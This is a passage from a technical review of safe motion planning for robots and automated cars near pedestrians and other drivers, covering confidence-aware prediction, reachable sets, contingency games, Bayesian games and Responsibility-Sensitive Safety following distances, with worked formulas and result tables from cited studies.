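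For years the calculation was too slow for fast robots or groups of people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaced the full calculation with 8,192 random samples of what a person might do, run in parallel on a graphics processor. This produced 125 predictions a second for one person. With up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, it produced 11 a second while the robot drove at 0.7 m/s on average.

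With several people in the room, however, the predictions covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious, a mild case of the freezing robot problem. Lu and colleagues fixed this by excluding fast movement from the predictions for anyone the camera showed standing still. This frees up space but gives less protection against someone who suddenly starts moving. They also reported near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour, and noticed that people often changed course because of the robot.

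### Planning against everything a driver could do

The alternative is to do without a model of goals and keep out of the other road user's *forward reachable set*, everywhere they could physically be at a given future time. If a car is travelling at speed v and can speed up or slow down by at most a, its distance along the road after t seconds lies between

vt − ½at² and vt + ½at².

With a = 3 m/s², the car could be up to 1.5 metres ahead of or behind its expected position after one second, 6 metres after two and 24 metres after four. An ego vehicle that stays outside the set at every moment cannot collide with that car, as long as the limit on acceleration is right and the sensors have located the car correctly. This holds even if the ego vehicle is wrong about the driver's goal, because the calculation uses no probabilities.

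Reachable sets grow with the square of time. If a car can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s², it can move over by a whole lane, about 3.5 metres, in about 1.5 seconds. On a two-lane road, two cars approaching each other, each at 20 m/s, together cover about 60 metres in that time. Any oncoming car further away than that could be in the ego vehicle's lane by the time they meet, so every plan for driving past it enters its reachable set. Drivers constantly pass each other this way, trusting each other to stay in lane.

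Part of this caution comes from treating the ego vehicle as if it had to fix its whole plan now. *Backward reachability* allows it to react. The method works backwards from collisions to find every situation from which the other driver could force one, even if the ego vehicle responded as well as possible:

safety(now) = min{ margin now, max over ego actions of [ min over the other driver's actions of safety(next) ] }

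The margin is the gap between the vehicles minus the smallest acceptable gap. The inner minimum represents the other driver's most dangerous available action, and the maximum represents the ego vehicle's best response. If the result is below zero, the situation is unsafe. This unsafe region is usually smaller than the one that forward sets produce, but the calculation still assumes that the other driver is trying to crash.

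### Shrinking the worst case in traffic

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) kept the worst-case calculation but restricted what the other driver could do in it. An ordinary planner drives the car until the car reaches the edge of the unsafe region, when a *safety monitor* takes over and steers it away.

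The monitor uses a model much like the Berkeley planner's, in which one driver leads and the other responds, but it doesn't assume that the automated car always leads. It keeps a joint belief over the human's role (leader or follower) and the value of β (0.1, 1 or 20). It then discards any human manoeuvre with a probability of 0.001 or less, finds the range of steering and acceleration in the rest, and guards against the worst case within that range. If the human's behaviour stops fitting either role, β falls, almost every manoeuvre becomes plausible, and the monitor returns to guarding against everything.

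Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters for each kind of driver in each of two settings. The figures are the share of time steps in which the monitor overrode the planner.

| Simulated human | Roundabout, full worst case | Roundabout, with belief | Highway, full worst case | Highway, with belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the model | 23.3% | 4.7% | 28.3% | 9.2% |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8% | 7.3% | 43.2% | 17.4% |
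| Ignores the other car | 42.1% | 41.7% | 64.8% | 62.3% |

Neither version had a collision. When the driver followed the model, using the belief removed most of the interventions. When the driver ignored the other car, as a distracted driver might, the monitor again became almost as cautious as the full worst case.

Further tests removed each part in turn. Without β, the monitor relied fully on its model of leaders and followers, and the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters. With β but a model in which people never react to the automated car, there were no collisions, but the monitor intervened in 24.7% of time steps even when the human was cooperating. Under that model, making room for the car is unexpected, so confidence was always low. A belief over β therefore makes a poor model safer, but the car still needs a good model to avoid unnecessary interventions.

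Recordings of real traffic suggest that even the reduced region is too large. Tian and colleagues replayed 200 encounters between human drivers, who often entered situations that the monitor would have classed as unsafe, though less often than if it had assumed the full worst case. Even a region based on the steering and acceleration that the other driver went on to use was more cautious than the human drivers.

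Many recent prediction systems are neural networks with no β. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) adds one by dividing the variance of the network's predicted steering and acceleration by β. At β = 1 the prediction is unchanged, and at β = 0.25 its standard deviation doubles. The car starts by giving a high and a low value of β equal probability, updates those probabilities as it observes the other driver, and computes a reachable set from the resulting prediction. In one simulation, a human driver made an unexpected U-turn at a junction. The car with this adjustment detected the possible collision two seconds earlier and stopped before the line, while the car without it crashed.

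### Learning one driver's range of control

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, also restrict the worst case, but without a model of goals or rationality. Their planner records how hard each nearby driver accelerates, brakes and swerves. It starts with a deliberately narrow range of accelerations, ±0.2 m/s² along the road and ±0.1 m/s² across it. When a driver's acceleration falls outside the range, the planner expands the range to the smallest ellipse that contains both the old range and the new observation.

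Over the planner's four-second horizon, the starting range lets a car drift 0.8 metres sideways from its expected path. If the driver accelerates sideways at 1 m/s² even once, the limit on that side grows to at least 8 metres, which is more than two lanes. The planner therefore leaves much more room for an erratic driver than for a steady one. The range never shrinks, unlike the belief over β, which recovers when the person becomes predictable.

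The planner turns each reachable set into a *barrier*, a rule about how quickly the ego vehicle may approach it. If d is the distance to the centre of the set, scaled so that d = 1 at its edge, the plan must satisfy

d(next) − 1 ≥ (1 − α) × (d(now) − 1).

With α = 0.8, the vehicle may use up at most 80% of its remaining margin in each 0.08-second step, so it never crosses the edge. The planner plans a safe and an efficient trajectory together, and applies this rule only to the safe one. It plans the efficient one on the assumption that every driver will keep a constant speed and direction. The two share their first five steps, or 0.4 seconds, so the vehicle can aim for the efficient trajectory while the safe one remains available.

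Yang and colleagues tested this on a cut-in based on the NGSIM traffic recordings. A car in the left lane moves one lane to the right, pauses, then abruptly moves right again just as the ego vehicle arrives. They ran each planner 33 times with different starting gaps.

| Planner | Collisions | Smallest gap | Mean speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumes constant speed and direction | 27.3% | 0.31 m | 19.86 m/s |
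| Fixed worst case, ±3 m/s² | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.75 m/s |
| Learned range, one trajectory | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.28 m/s |
| Learned range, two trajectories | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.31 m/s |

The full method was 23% faster than the fixed worst-case planner and only 3% slower than the planner that collided in 9 of its 33 runs. The earlier design in the third row learned drivers' ranges in the same way but had to avoid every reachable set with a single trajectory, and it was slower than the worst-case planner. Most of the gain in speed therefore seems to come from planning a second trajectory rather than from learning the range.

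The 0% collision rate is also limited evidence of safety, because all 33 runs used the same cut-in and a true rate of several per cent could still produce no collisions in 33 runs. Yang and colleagues prove that their plans stay safe as long as the driver stays within the learned range. For continuous driving, the proof also requires the range to stay unchanged for longer than the four-second planning period. The guarantee therefore lapses when a driver acts outside that range, which is likely early in an encounter because the range starts narrow.

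Poor sensors can eliminate the method's advantage. The planner calculates acceleration from measured positions and speeds, so a measurement error can look like a swerve. With ten times the noise, the mean speed dropped to 15.9 m/s, about the same as in the worst-case planner's original runs, though there were still no collisions.

### Assuming the worst of a partner

Most of the tests so far replayed recorded movements or used simulated people who followed preset rules. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, tested what happens when both sides run the same planner and each has to predict the other. Their vehicles resemble powered wheelchairs and travel in pairs so that the passengers can talk. Morales and Ferreri used inverse reinforcement learning to learn most of the reward function from 409 minutes of driving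 by ten pairs of people, and adjusted some of the weights by hand.

Each vehicle lists possible movements for itself and its partner and scores every combination for both. In the standard version, it picks the combination with the best joint score and carries out its own part. The vehicles exchange only their positions and speeds, but because they score the combinations in the same way, they should choose the same one. Morales and Ferreri compared this with other assumptions about the partner in 24 pairs of simulated runs each, along a corridor with traffic cones.

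A vehicle that assumed its partner would take the worst available action made less progress than the standard version, by 0.054 ± 0.034 on a scale where the standard version scored 0.87 in clockwise runs. In anticlockwise runs, stalls rose from 0.08 to 0.42 per run with this assumption, but across both directions the increase was 0.08 ± 0.16 per run, which could easily be chance. The researchers could not detect any improvement in safety.

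Another version predicted that the partner would take any contested gap, and so gave way. Because both vehicles made the same prediction, neither moved. Stalls in clockwise runs rose from none to 0.42 per run, and progress fell from 0.87 to 0.81. The prediction would have been reasonable with a more assertive partner. The Berkeley planner has the opposite danger, since two drivers who both expect to lead may both keep going.

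Replaying the human recordings would not have exposed either problem. Over the next three seconds, the worst-case planner's choices differed from what the human drivers did by an average of 1.66 metres, compared with 1.65 for the standard planner. A recorded driver moves on whatever the planner does, so a replay cannot show that a live driver might stop and wait too.

These vehicles shared a destination and had a reason to stay together, so the sizes of the effects are weak evidence about strangers at a junction. But the mutual deferral depends only on both sides using the same rule, so it could occur wherever two cars with the same software meet.

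### When the surprise comes too late

Confidence falls only after someone has done something surprising, and by then the car may not have room to stop. In the pedestrian example, confidence fell from 97% to 17% over two sideways steps. If each step takes half a second, a car at 13 m/s (about 30 mph) travels 13 metres during the two steps, and braking at 7 m/s² it needs another 12 metres to stop. If the pedestrian turns into the road 20 metres ahead, the car can stop in time, with little room to spare, only if it brakes after the first step rather than waiting for the second.

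Faster computation helps only a little. Lu and colleagues calculate that when a walker and a robot approach each other, the gap between them shrinks by 0.24 metres during a prediction that takes a tenth of a second. Their method cuts this to about 2 centimetres, but the robot still has to wait for the walker to show a change of mind. Capping confidence doesn't help much either. With a cap of 97%, the predicted chance of three left steps in a row is still well under the 1% limit, so the planner would treat the spot those steps lead to as clear until the walker's first sideways step.

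Designers can at least calculate how late the warning might be. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) treats the robot's estimate of a person's goal as a state that changes with each action the robot observes. It then uses reachable sets to calculate the shortest and longest times the robot could take to learn that goal. If the longest time exceeds the time the car needs to stop, the car has to slow down before it has any evidence.

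*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds this into the planning. It uses the backward calculation described above, but a situation now includes the car's belief as well as everyone's position. In its example, a person crossing the road may be a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 m/s along the crossing, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s. When the car's belief in one of these types drops below a threshold, say 20%, the calculation assumes the person won't act in ways that only that type could. But it also includes every way the person's next movements could push the belief back above 20%, and the car must always keep enough room to respond if that happens. The imagined opponent may even hide its type at first to cause a crash later.

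In one simulated crossing, the car probed the other person by turning left, much as in the Berkeley group's work, and the response showed that the person was a pedestrian. Hu and colleagues compared four planners in 1,000 simulated crossings each, counting a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

| Planner | Failures | Mean time | Failures when people break the 20% rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
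| Trusts the likelier type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Ignores types below 20% | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Always guards against both types | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| Plans for changes in belief | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

Planning for changes in belief made the car as safe as full worst-case planning and almost as quick as trusting the likelier type. This result depends on the probabilities the car assigns to each type. In the last column, where people could act as a type the car considered only 5% likely, the new planner failed about as often as the one that ignored unlikely types.

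The gap was much wider in a larger simulation with nine possible destinations, where the solution had to be approximated by reinforcement learning and the guarantee no longer applied. Against an opponent trained to cause crashes within the rule, the new planner failed in 5.7% of trials. When the opponent could break the rule, the new planner failed in 36.4% of trials, while the planner that always guarded against both types failed in 8.1% but did not complete the crossing safely within ten seconds in 84.4%. With people who simply headed for a destination with slightly noisy movements, the new planner failed in 0.5% of trials.

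The 20% rule is open to the objection about lateness, because it assumes that nobody does anything dangerous until the car has had some sign that they might. A pedestrian who drifts towards the kerb and looks over their shoulder gives a sign, if the car's model can use it, but a child who runs out after a ball may not. Lowering the threshold protects against more of these cases. At zero, the car guards against every listed type at all times, and the crossing again takes 6.27 seconds.

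## Contingency games, 2023: plans that wait for a goal to become clear

Planning for every way a car's belief could change takes so much computing power that Hu and colleagues had to approximate the solution once there were nine possible destinations. In *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023) simplify the problem by assuming that the other person's goal will become clear at one moment, the *branching time*. The car then switches from the contingency plan's shared opening to the continuation for that goal.

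In the main example, a car approaches a pedestrian in the middle of the road. The pedestrian is walking to the right but has just looked back, and may return to the left. If they carry on, the car can slow slightly and pass on the left. If they turn back, it has to brake and pass on the right. A driver who gambles on the more likely outcome heads left at once, and a very cautious driver stops and waits. An experienced driver lifts off the accelerator and aims left, but stays ready to brake and swerve right.

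### The game

The pedestrian's movements depend partly on what the car does, so Peters and colleagues treat the encounter as a game. Neither player leads, unlike in the Berkeley planner, where the car led and the human followed. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no player can do better by changing only their own plan.

The planner computes a pair of plans for each possible goal, one for the car and one for the pedestrian. If b(left) and b(right) are the car's beliefs about the pedestrian's goal, the car minimises

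b(left) × cost(car plan L, pedestrian plan L) + b(right) × cost(car plan R, pedestrian plan R)

under two conditions:

- Each pair of plans must satisfy the safety constraints, which here include passing behind the pedestrian.
- Car plans L and R must use identical controls until the branching time.

Pedestrian plan L must be the best response to car plan L for a pedestrian who wants to go left, and likewise for R. In effect, the car plays against two imaginary pedestrians, each of whom reacts only to the car plan for their own goal.

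The probabilities affect the planner's objective but not its safety constraints. A goal with a probability of 1% restricts the shared opening of the plan as much as one with 50%. The planner therefore plans for the worst case on collisions, at least among the listed goals, and averages everything else by probability. In one solution, the car inches forward in a way that suits the pedestrian going left, the case to which the planner assigns the higher probability, but keeps a workable plan for the other case.

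An exact model would track how each possible action changes the car's belief, but such games are generally too hard to solve. Peters and colleagues instead keep the belief fixed until the branching time, when it becomes certain. They also set the branching time before the optimisation starts, so the optimisation doesn't reward movements that would make the pedestrian reveal their goal sooner, like those of the Berkeley group's probing car.

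### Branching at once, later or never

The plans cover 25 steps of 0.2 seconds, or five seconds. If the branching time is the first step, the plans have no shared opening, and each is the best plan for a known goal. The car has to pick one, normally the plan for the more likely goal. If both goals are equally likely, picking the plan for a pedestrian going left puts the car on a collision course half the time.

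If the branching time is the last step, a single sequence of controls has to be safe against both imaginary pedestrians for the full five seconds. The car then treats both sides of the road as blocked and brakes hard.

Peters and colleagues computed plans for every branching time from 1 to 25, starting the pedestrian from 70 positions. Plans that branched at the fifth step, after about a second, had a lower average cost than plans that never branched. Their cost was especially low when the pedestrian started in the middle of the road, because the road would be clear by the time the car arrived, whichever way the pedestrian went.

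### Creeping in the left turn

The costs of creeping forward in the left-turn example assume a contingency plan, in which the car creeps for a moment and then either completes the turn or stops. The table compares this plan with two others that also begin by creeping, using a probability of 0.7 that the other driver will yield.

| Plan | Cost if the driver yields | Cost if the driver keeps going | Expected cost |
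| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creep, then turn regardless | 2 | 100 | 31.4 |
| Creep, then stop regardless | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Creep, then turn or stop once the goal is clear | 2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A planner that never branches has to choose one of the fixed plans, so it waits. A planner that branches at once plans to go if the driver yields and wait if not, for an expected cost of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. This is lower than the expected cost of creeping, but the car can follow this plan only if the driver's goal is already known. If the car acts on the likelier goal instead, it goes, and the expected cost is 30.

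Creeping is worthwhile only if the car correctly infers the driver's intention before it has to commit. If the car has probability m of mistaking a driver who keeps going for one who is yielding, the expected cost of the contingency plan is 3.2 + 28.2m, which is worse than waiting once m exceeds about 6%.

### Estimating when the goal will be clear

After each step, the planner compares the pedestrian's observed state, such as their position, with the state it had predicted for each goal:

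new belief(goal) ∝ old belief(goal) × N(observed state; predicted state for that goal, σ²)

N is the normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the prediction. The number σ describes how loosely people follow the predicted path, so a large σ is like a small rationality coefficient β, and each observation changes the belief less.

Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time from the entropy of the planner's belief about the goal, scaled so that an even split between the goals has an entropy of 1. For each goal, the planner assumes that the person follows the predicted path exactly and finds the first step at which the entropy would drop to 0.25 or less. With two goals, an entropy of 0.25 means that one of them has a probability of about 96%. The latest of these steps becomes the branching time, since the goal should be clear by then, whichever it is.

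In the left turn, each slight slowing multiplies the odds that the driver is yielding by about four, and each moment of holding speed divides them by four. Suppose the car starts with a 70% belief that the driver is yielding. If that is correct, two observations would raise the belief to 97%. If the driver is instead keeping going, the car would need three observations to reach 96% belief in that goal, so the rule puts the branching time three observations ahead. Halving β makes the driver less predictable, so each observation changes the odds by a factor of only about two, and the car has to keep both options open for six observations.

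The rule is somewhat optimistic, because real people stray from the predicted path and change their plans. If the car expects the goal to become clear too early, it can reach a place where no single next action is safe for both goals, while expecting it too late only makes the car slower than necessary. Replanning at every step, as Peters and colleagues do, reduces this risk but can't undo a bad approach. They chose the 0.25 threshold because it worked best in their tests, so another road might need a different value.

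Other planners base the branching time on how long the car can safely wait. Zheng and colleagues describe using reachable sets to find the last moment at which the shared opening still allows a safe continuation for every modelled outcome. This limit depends on where the vehicles could go, not on how soon the car will learn the other driver's goal, so it can be overly cautious. They suggest treating it as a safe deadline and using a less conservative method to choose an earlier branching time.

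### Jaywalking and overtaking in simulation

Peters and colleagues then ran six-second drives in which the car replanned every 0.2 seconds. At the start of each drive, the car treated the other person's two possible goals as equally likely. The tests covered a grid of 70 initial states, with each goal as the true one and five levels of human rationality.

The experiments covered the jaywalking scene and a highway scene with three vehicles. On the highway, the automated car was trying to overtake a human driver who was coming up behind slow traffic and might change lanes to pass it. The automated car was not allowed to overtake on the side the human was moving to.

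Two of the planners made a single prediction, one using the most likely goal and the other assuming that everyone would keep a constant velocity. Both failed significantly more often than the planners that planned for several possible goals, all of which failed in less than 1% of runs at every level of rationality. Among those, the contingency planner had lower costs than the planner that assumed its uncertainty would never resolve.

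The lower cost depended on a good estimate of the branching time. A version that always expected to know the goal at the next step did worse than the one using the entropy rule, while a version given the true branching time, calculated afterwards from a trial run, did better than both. In these tests, keeping several goals in the plan prevented most of the failures, and timing the branch well made the car more efficient.

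In some runs, the person's first movements suggested the wrong goal. The planner that used only the most likely goal committed to the wrong one and crashed. The non-branching planner braked and did not accelerate until the uncertainty had gone. The contingency planner avoided the collision with less braking.

The simulated pedestrian in these tests behaved as the planner expects. The researchers generated its movements by solving the same kind of game with the true goal filled in, so it always had one of the two listed goals and always tried to avoid the car. The failure rates fairly compare ways to handle an unknown goal, but they are a poor guide to how often the car would hit a real pedestrian.

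### LUCIDGames and the other driver's uncertainty

Plans with a shared opening are older than contingency games. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2013 planner by Hardy and Campbell that computed a path for each prediction of where an obstacle would go, with all the paths sharing the same initial segment. Such planners usually predict before they plan, so the predicted driver doesn't react to the car.

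LUCIDGames, the goal-estimating algorithm from 2020, did include reactions, because it solved a game between the drivers. It also estimated continuous quantities such as desired speed, so it didn't need a short list of goals. But Peters and colleagues class it among the planners that treat uncertainty as fixed for the length of the plan. Such a planner may learn a lot between plans, but none of its plans allow for what it will learn while following them. Contingency games keep the reactions and add the branches, but they need a finite list of goals. Peters and colleagues suggest that sampling, as in LUCIDGames, could extend their method to continuous quantities.

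In a contingency game, only the car is uncertain, and the imaginary pedestrians respond to its plan as if they knew it. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) models every road user as uncertain, using a *Bayesian game*. Each road user has several possible types, such as fast and slow, and knows only the probabilities of the others' types. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each type of each road user follows the plan that is best on average against the others' possible types.

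This requires everyone to hold the same probabilities. Huang and colleagues justify this by assuming all road users can see one another's past movements and will draw similar conclusions from them. That seems a strong assumption to make about a human driver who has never met an automated car.

They compared the Bayesian planner with one that acted on the most likely types, using 500 simulations of an intersection and 500 of a merge. Each set covered 100 starting situations, with five random draws of the other vehicles' intended speeds for each situation. They ran both planners with and without updating the probabilities during the encounter. The table gives the average smallest distance between the ego vehicle and the others.

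| Planner | Intersection | Merge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likeliest types, no updating | 2.39 m | 2.12 m |
| All types, no updating | 2.83 m | 2.35 m |
| Likeliest types, with updating | 2.87 m | 2.20 m |
| All types, with updating | 2.95 m | 2.32 m |

At the intersection, considering every type increased the distance by an average of 44 centimetres when the car couldn't update its probabilities, but by only 8 centimetres when it could. The benefit was smaller because a car that learns the other vehicles' types quickly has less need to plan for all of them. These averages don't show some dangerous cases. In one run at the intersection, the car gave each of the two other vehicles a 51% probability of being slow. The likeliest-type planner tried to cross in front of both and crashed when they turned out to be fast, while the Bayesian planner crossed safely.

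The Bayesian planner in this comparison made one unbranched plan for the ego vehicle. The results therefore support considering several goals, but they don't test whether it helps to plan for finding out later which goal is true. The other vehicles also knew everyone's intentions, so the simulations left out the mutual uncertainty that the Bayesian game was meant to capture.

### Computing time

Contingency games grow quickly because the planner needs a continuation for every combination of goals. One nearby car with two possible goals gives two combinations, and five such cars give 2⁵ = 32. Peters and colleagues say that the time their technique takes to solve a game generally scales with the cube of the problem's size. On that basis, 16 times as many combinations would take about 4,000 times as long, even before counting the additional cars in each one.

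Huang and colleagues found a simpler way to solve games in which both road users in a near miss receive the same penalty. Such a game has a *potential function*, a single quantity that rises and falls with a road user's own expected cost whenever that road user changes plan. If no one can lower it by changing their own plan, the plans are in equilibrium. The computer can therefore solve one optimisation problem instead of several linked ones, and can divide the work between processors. Assuming equal penalties simplifies the mathematics, but a cyclist has much more to lose from a near miss than a lorry driver does.

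They proved that contingency games also have a potential function under this assumption and compared their solver with the original on a two-car overtaking manoeuvre.

| Possible goals | Original solver | Huang and colleagues' solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.275 s | 0.006 s |
| 4 | 0.286 s | 0.009 s |
| 6 | 0.491 s | 0.014 s |
| 8 | 1.199 s | 0.042 s |
| 10 | 22.771 s | 0.059 s |

With ten goals, the original solver would be too slow to use on the road, since a car travelling at 20 m/s covers more than 450 metres in the 22.8 seconds it takes. The faster solver penalises differences between the openings of the car's plans rather than requiring them to be identical. The openings become identical only as the penalty grows without limit.

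Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, took a similar approach to the constraints themselves. Their solver replaces strict limits with penalties, which removes many of the variables that slow down other solvers. On a crosswalk scene from Peters and colleagues, with plans of 25 steps, it took 0.006 seconds on average, while the existing solvers they timed took more than a second. The resulting paths differed slightly from the reference solutions, which usually doesn't matter. But a penalty, unlike a strict limit, also lets the planner give up a little safety to improve its objective value.

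These solvers make games with a handful of goals practical, but the number of goal combinations still grows with each added road user. Zheng and colleagues point out that planners in dense traffic usually have to prune the tree of possible futures, and may discard a critical one.

### Where the list of goals comes from

Peters and colleagues assume someone has already supplied a suitable list of goals. In the jaywalking scene, the goals are left and right. A pedestrian who freezes in the middle of the road, startled by the car, has neither goal, so the model is misspecified. The efficient plans for a pedestrian in the middle of the road relied on the road being clear by the time the car arrived. Replanning would help, because each new prediction starts from the pedestrian's current position, but each new plan would still assume that they were about to walk off.

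A longer list of possible goals protects against more surprises, but the plans take longer to compute. It also restricts the car more, since the shared opening of the plans has to be safe for every goal on the list. With enough goals, the car again brakes for everything, as it would if its plans didn't account for learning more later.

Schweppe and Schmuck keep the list short by changing it with the situation. The upper layer of their system stores a map of possible situations, the moves available in each, and the ego vehicle's long-term task. Whenever the situation changes, this layer passes the other agents' possible next moves to a contingency game, which plans the actual motion. The upper layer also keeps the vehicle working towards its task, because a planner that only avoids collisions might not get into the right-hand lane in time for its exit.

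They tested this with a small wheeled robot whose task was to enter an area it must never share with another robot. Without the contingency game, it drove straight in, and the other robot followed, so both were in the area at once. With the game, it anticipated the other robot's move and went to a neighbouring area instead. It then started towards its target area as the other robot was leaving, so it could enter soon after the area was free.

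An engineer still has to supply the map of situations, and the game leaves out any move the map omits. Schweppe and Schmuck also apply some safety rules only when the belief in the relevant situation passes a threshold, because rules for different situations can conflict with the vehicle's current target. This removes some of the protection in the original game, where even an unlikely goal restricts the car.

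### A real car at a T-junction

Huang and colleagues tried their planner on small robots moving at about 0.15 m/s, with a motion-capture system tracking everyone's position. The evidence from a full-sized car comes from a simpler contingency planner that doesn't solve a game. In *Decision-theoretic MPC*, Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023) give their car two plans that are identical for the first 0.4 seconds. They weight the cost of each plan by the probability that the car will need it, much as Peters and colleagues do.

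In the road test, the automated car approached a T-junction where it had the right of way. A person drove another car towards the junction at a speed that suggested they wouldn't yield, then braked at the last moment. The automated car slowed while the other driver's intention was unclear, and kept enough distance to stop before the junction. Once the driver was clearly yielding, the automated car dropped the plan to stop and accelerated back to its normal speed.

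The car always branched after 0.4 seconds, so it didn't need an estimate of when the driver's goal would become clear. Because that could easily be too early, Taş and colleagues required that full braking during the shared opening would still stop the car in time, with a chosen probability that allowed for errors in measured position and speed. If the driver's goal was still unclear after 0.4 seconds, the car had lost only a little speed.

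They report that the car succeeded consistently in these runs. The test shows that this kind of planning can run on a real car, but perception and prediction were easy because the other car sent its position and speed by radio and the planner had only two manoeuvres to consider. Taş and colleagues say that adding more manoeuvres would make it harder to identify ones that don't conflict, and could make replanning too slow.

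### Knowing the goal but not who goes first

A contingency game treats the other person's behaviour as settled once their goal is known, but often it isn't. For example, two drivers may approach a gap between parked vehicles from opposite ends, each knowing that the other wants to get through. If one goes first, the other's best response is to wait, so there are two equilibria, one for each order. The drivers' goals don't determine which one they will follow.

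Peters and colleagues' solver looks for a *local* equilibrium, in which no one would gain by slightly changing their own plan. It returns one solution and can't determine whether the human driver expects the same one. If the solution has the automated car going first and the driver also expects to go first, both will enter the gap. Huang and colleagues warn that a planner that relies on a single equilibrium can cause a catastrophe when people don't follow it. Their potential function guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is unique.

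The game also assumes that the other person will help avoid a collision. In Peters and colleagues' simulations, the safety constraints apply to everyone, so a plan can count as safe even if it relies on the pedestrian slowing down or stepping aside. A distracted pedestrian might do neither, even if the car is right about where they are going.

A planner can handle several equilibria by treating them like goals. Zheng and colleagues describe a lane-merging planner that solves for more than one equilibrium and gives each its own branch. The car can then start with a movement that works whichever car goes first, and watch which order the other driver seems to be following. But each equilibrium adds another branch to the plan, and the shared opening movement has to be safe in all of them.

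## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, 2017: fixed assumptions in place of inferred goals

Most of the planners described so far need a list of the goals or reward functions that other road users might have. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a way to plan without such a list. Under their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), the car assumes only that others will stay within fixed limits on how hard they brake, accelerate and swerve, and it must keep enough distance to cope with anything they do within those limits.

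### Why leave goals out

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving a car a long way cannot prove its decisions safe. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours, which at 30 mph is 30 million miles. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash. They expect the public to demand that machines be a thousand times safer, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles, and the test must start again whenever the planning software changes. Less severe crashes are more common and so provide evidence sooner, but a planner that keeps learning from new demonstrations would still have to keep restarting the test.

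Simulation doesn't solve this, in their view, because a simulator that is accurate for one way of driving may be wrong for another. People may react to a new manoeuvre in ways that nobody has recorded. The Berkeley group's driver model had a similar weakness, and it often crashed when other researchers tried it on real motorway traffic.

A limit on braking is much easier to check. The car behind needs the same distance whether the driver in front brakes for a child, a missed turning or a dropped phone. It can also handle each nearby car separately, by calculating the highest safe acceleration for each one and staying within the lowest limit. Each extra car therefore adds one calculation, whereas in a contingency game it multiplies the combinations of goals.

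### The safe following distance

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present them as one interpretation of the *duty of care*, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

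To derive the distance for the first rule, suppose a car is travelling at speed v behind another at speed u. The driver in front suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking the model allows for. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, and at worst it is accelerating at a during that time. It then brakes at b or more until it stops. Before stopping, the rear car covers at most

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

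and the front car covers at least u² / 2B. The gap has to make up the difference:

safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough when b is smaller than B, because once the two speeds are equal, the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

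Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 second, and the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² while responding and can brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the leader may brake at 8 m/s², the distance is

20 + 1 + 22² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

If the leader brakes at no more than 5 m/s², the last term becomes 40 and the distance falls to 41.5 metres. The table adds two more cases and shows how many cars per hour could use one lane if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

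| Response time | Own braking, at least | Leader's braking, at most | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | No limit | 81.5 m | 830 |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 41.5 m | 1,550 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m | 2,670 |

With no limit on the leader's braking, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would rule out normal traffic. A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, so the assumptions in the two middle rows would also cause queues. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that a version of RSS could eliminate crashes without reducing traffic flow. The last row suggests that this is possible for a car with quick responses and dependable brakes, but the car could not count on braking at 6 m/s² on a wet road.

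Suppose the car stays 41.5 metres behind the leader, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s² after all. In the worst case, the car hits the leader at about 11 m/s. But if the car holds its speed during the one-second response time and then brakes as hard as the leader, it stops with more than 20 metres to spare. The formula combines several pessimistic assumptions, so the car can often avoid a collision even if one of them is wrong.

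### The required response

When the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance, the car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a *proper response*. For the first ρ seconds, its acceleration must not exceed a. It must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again.

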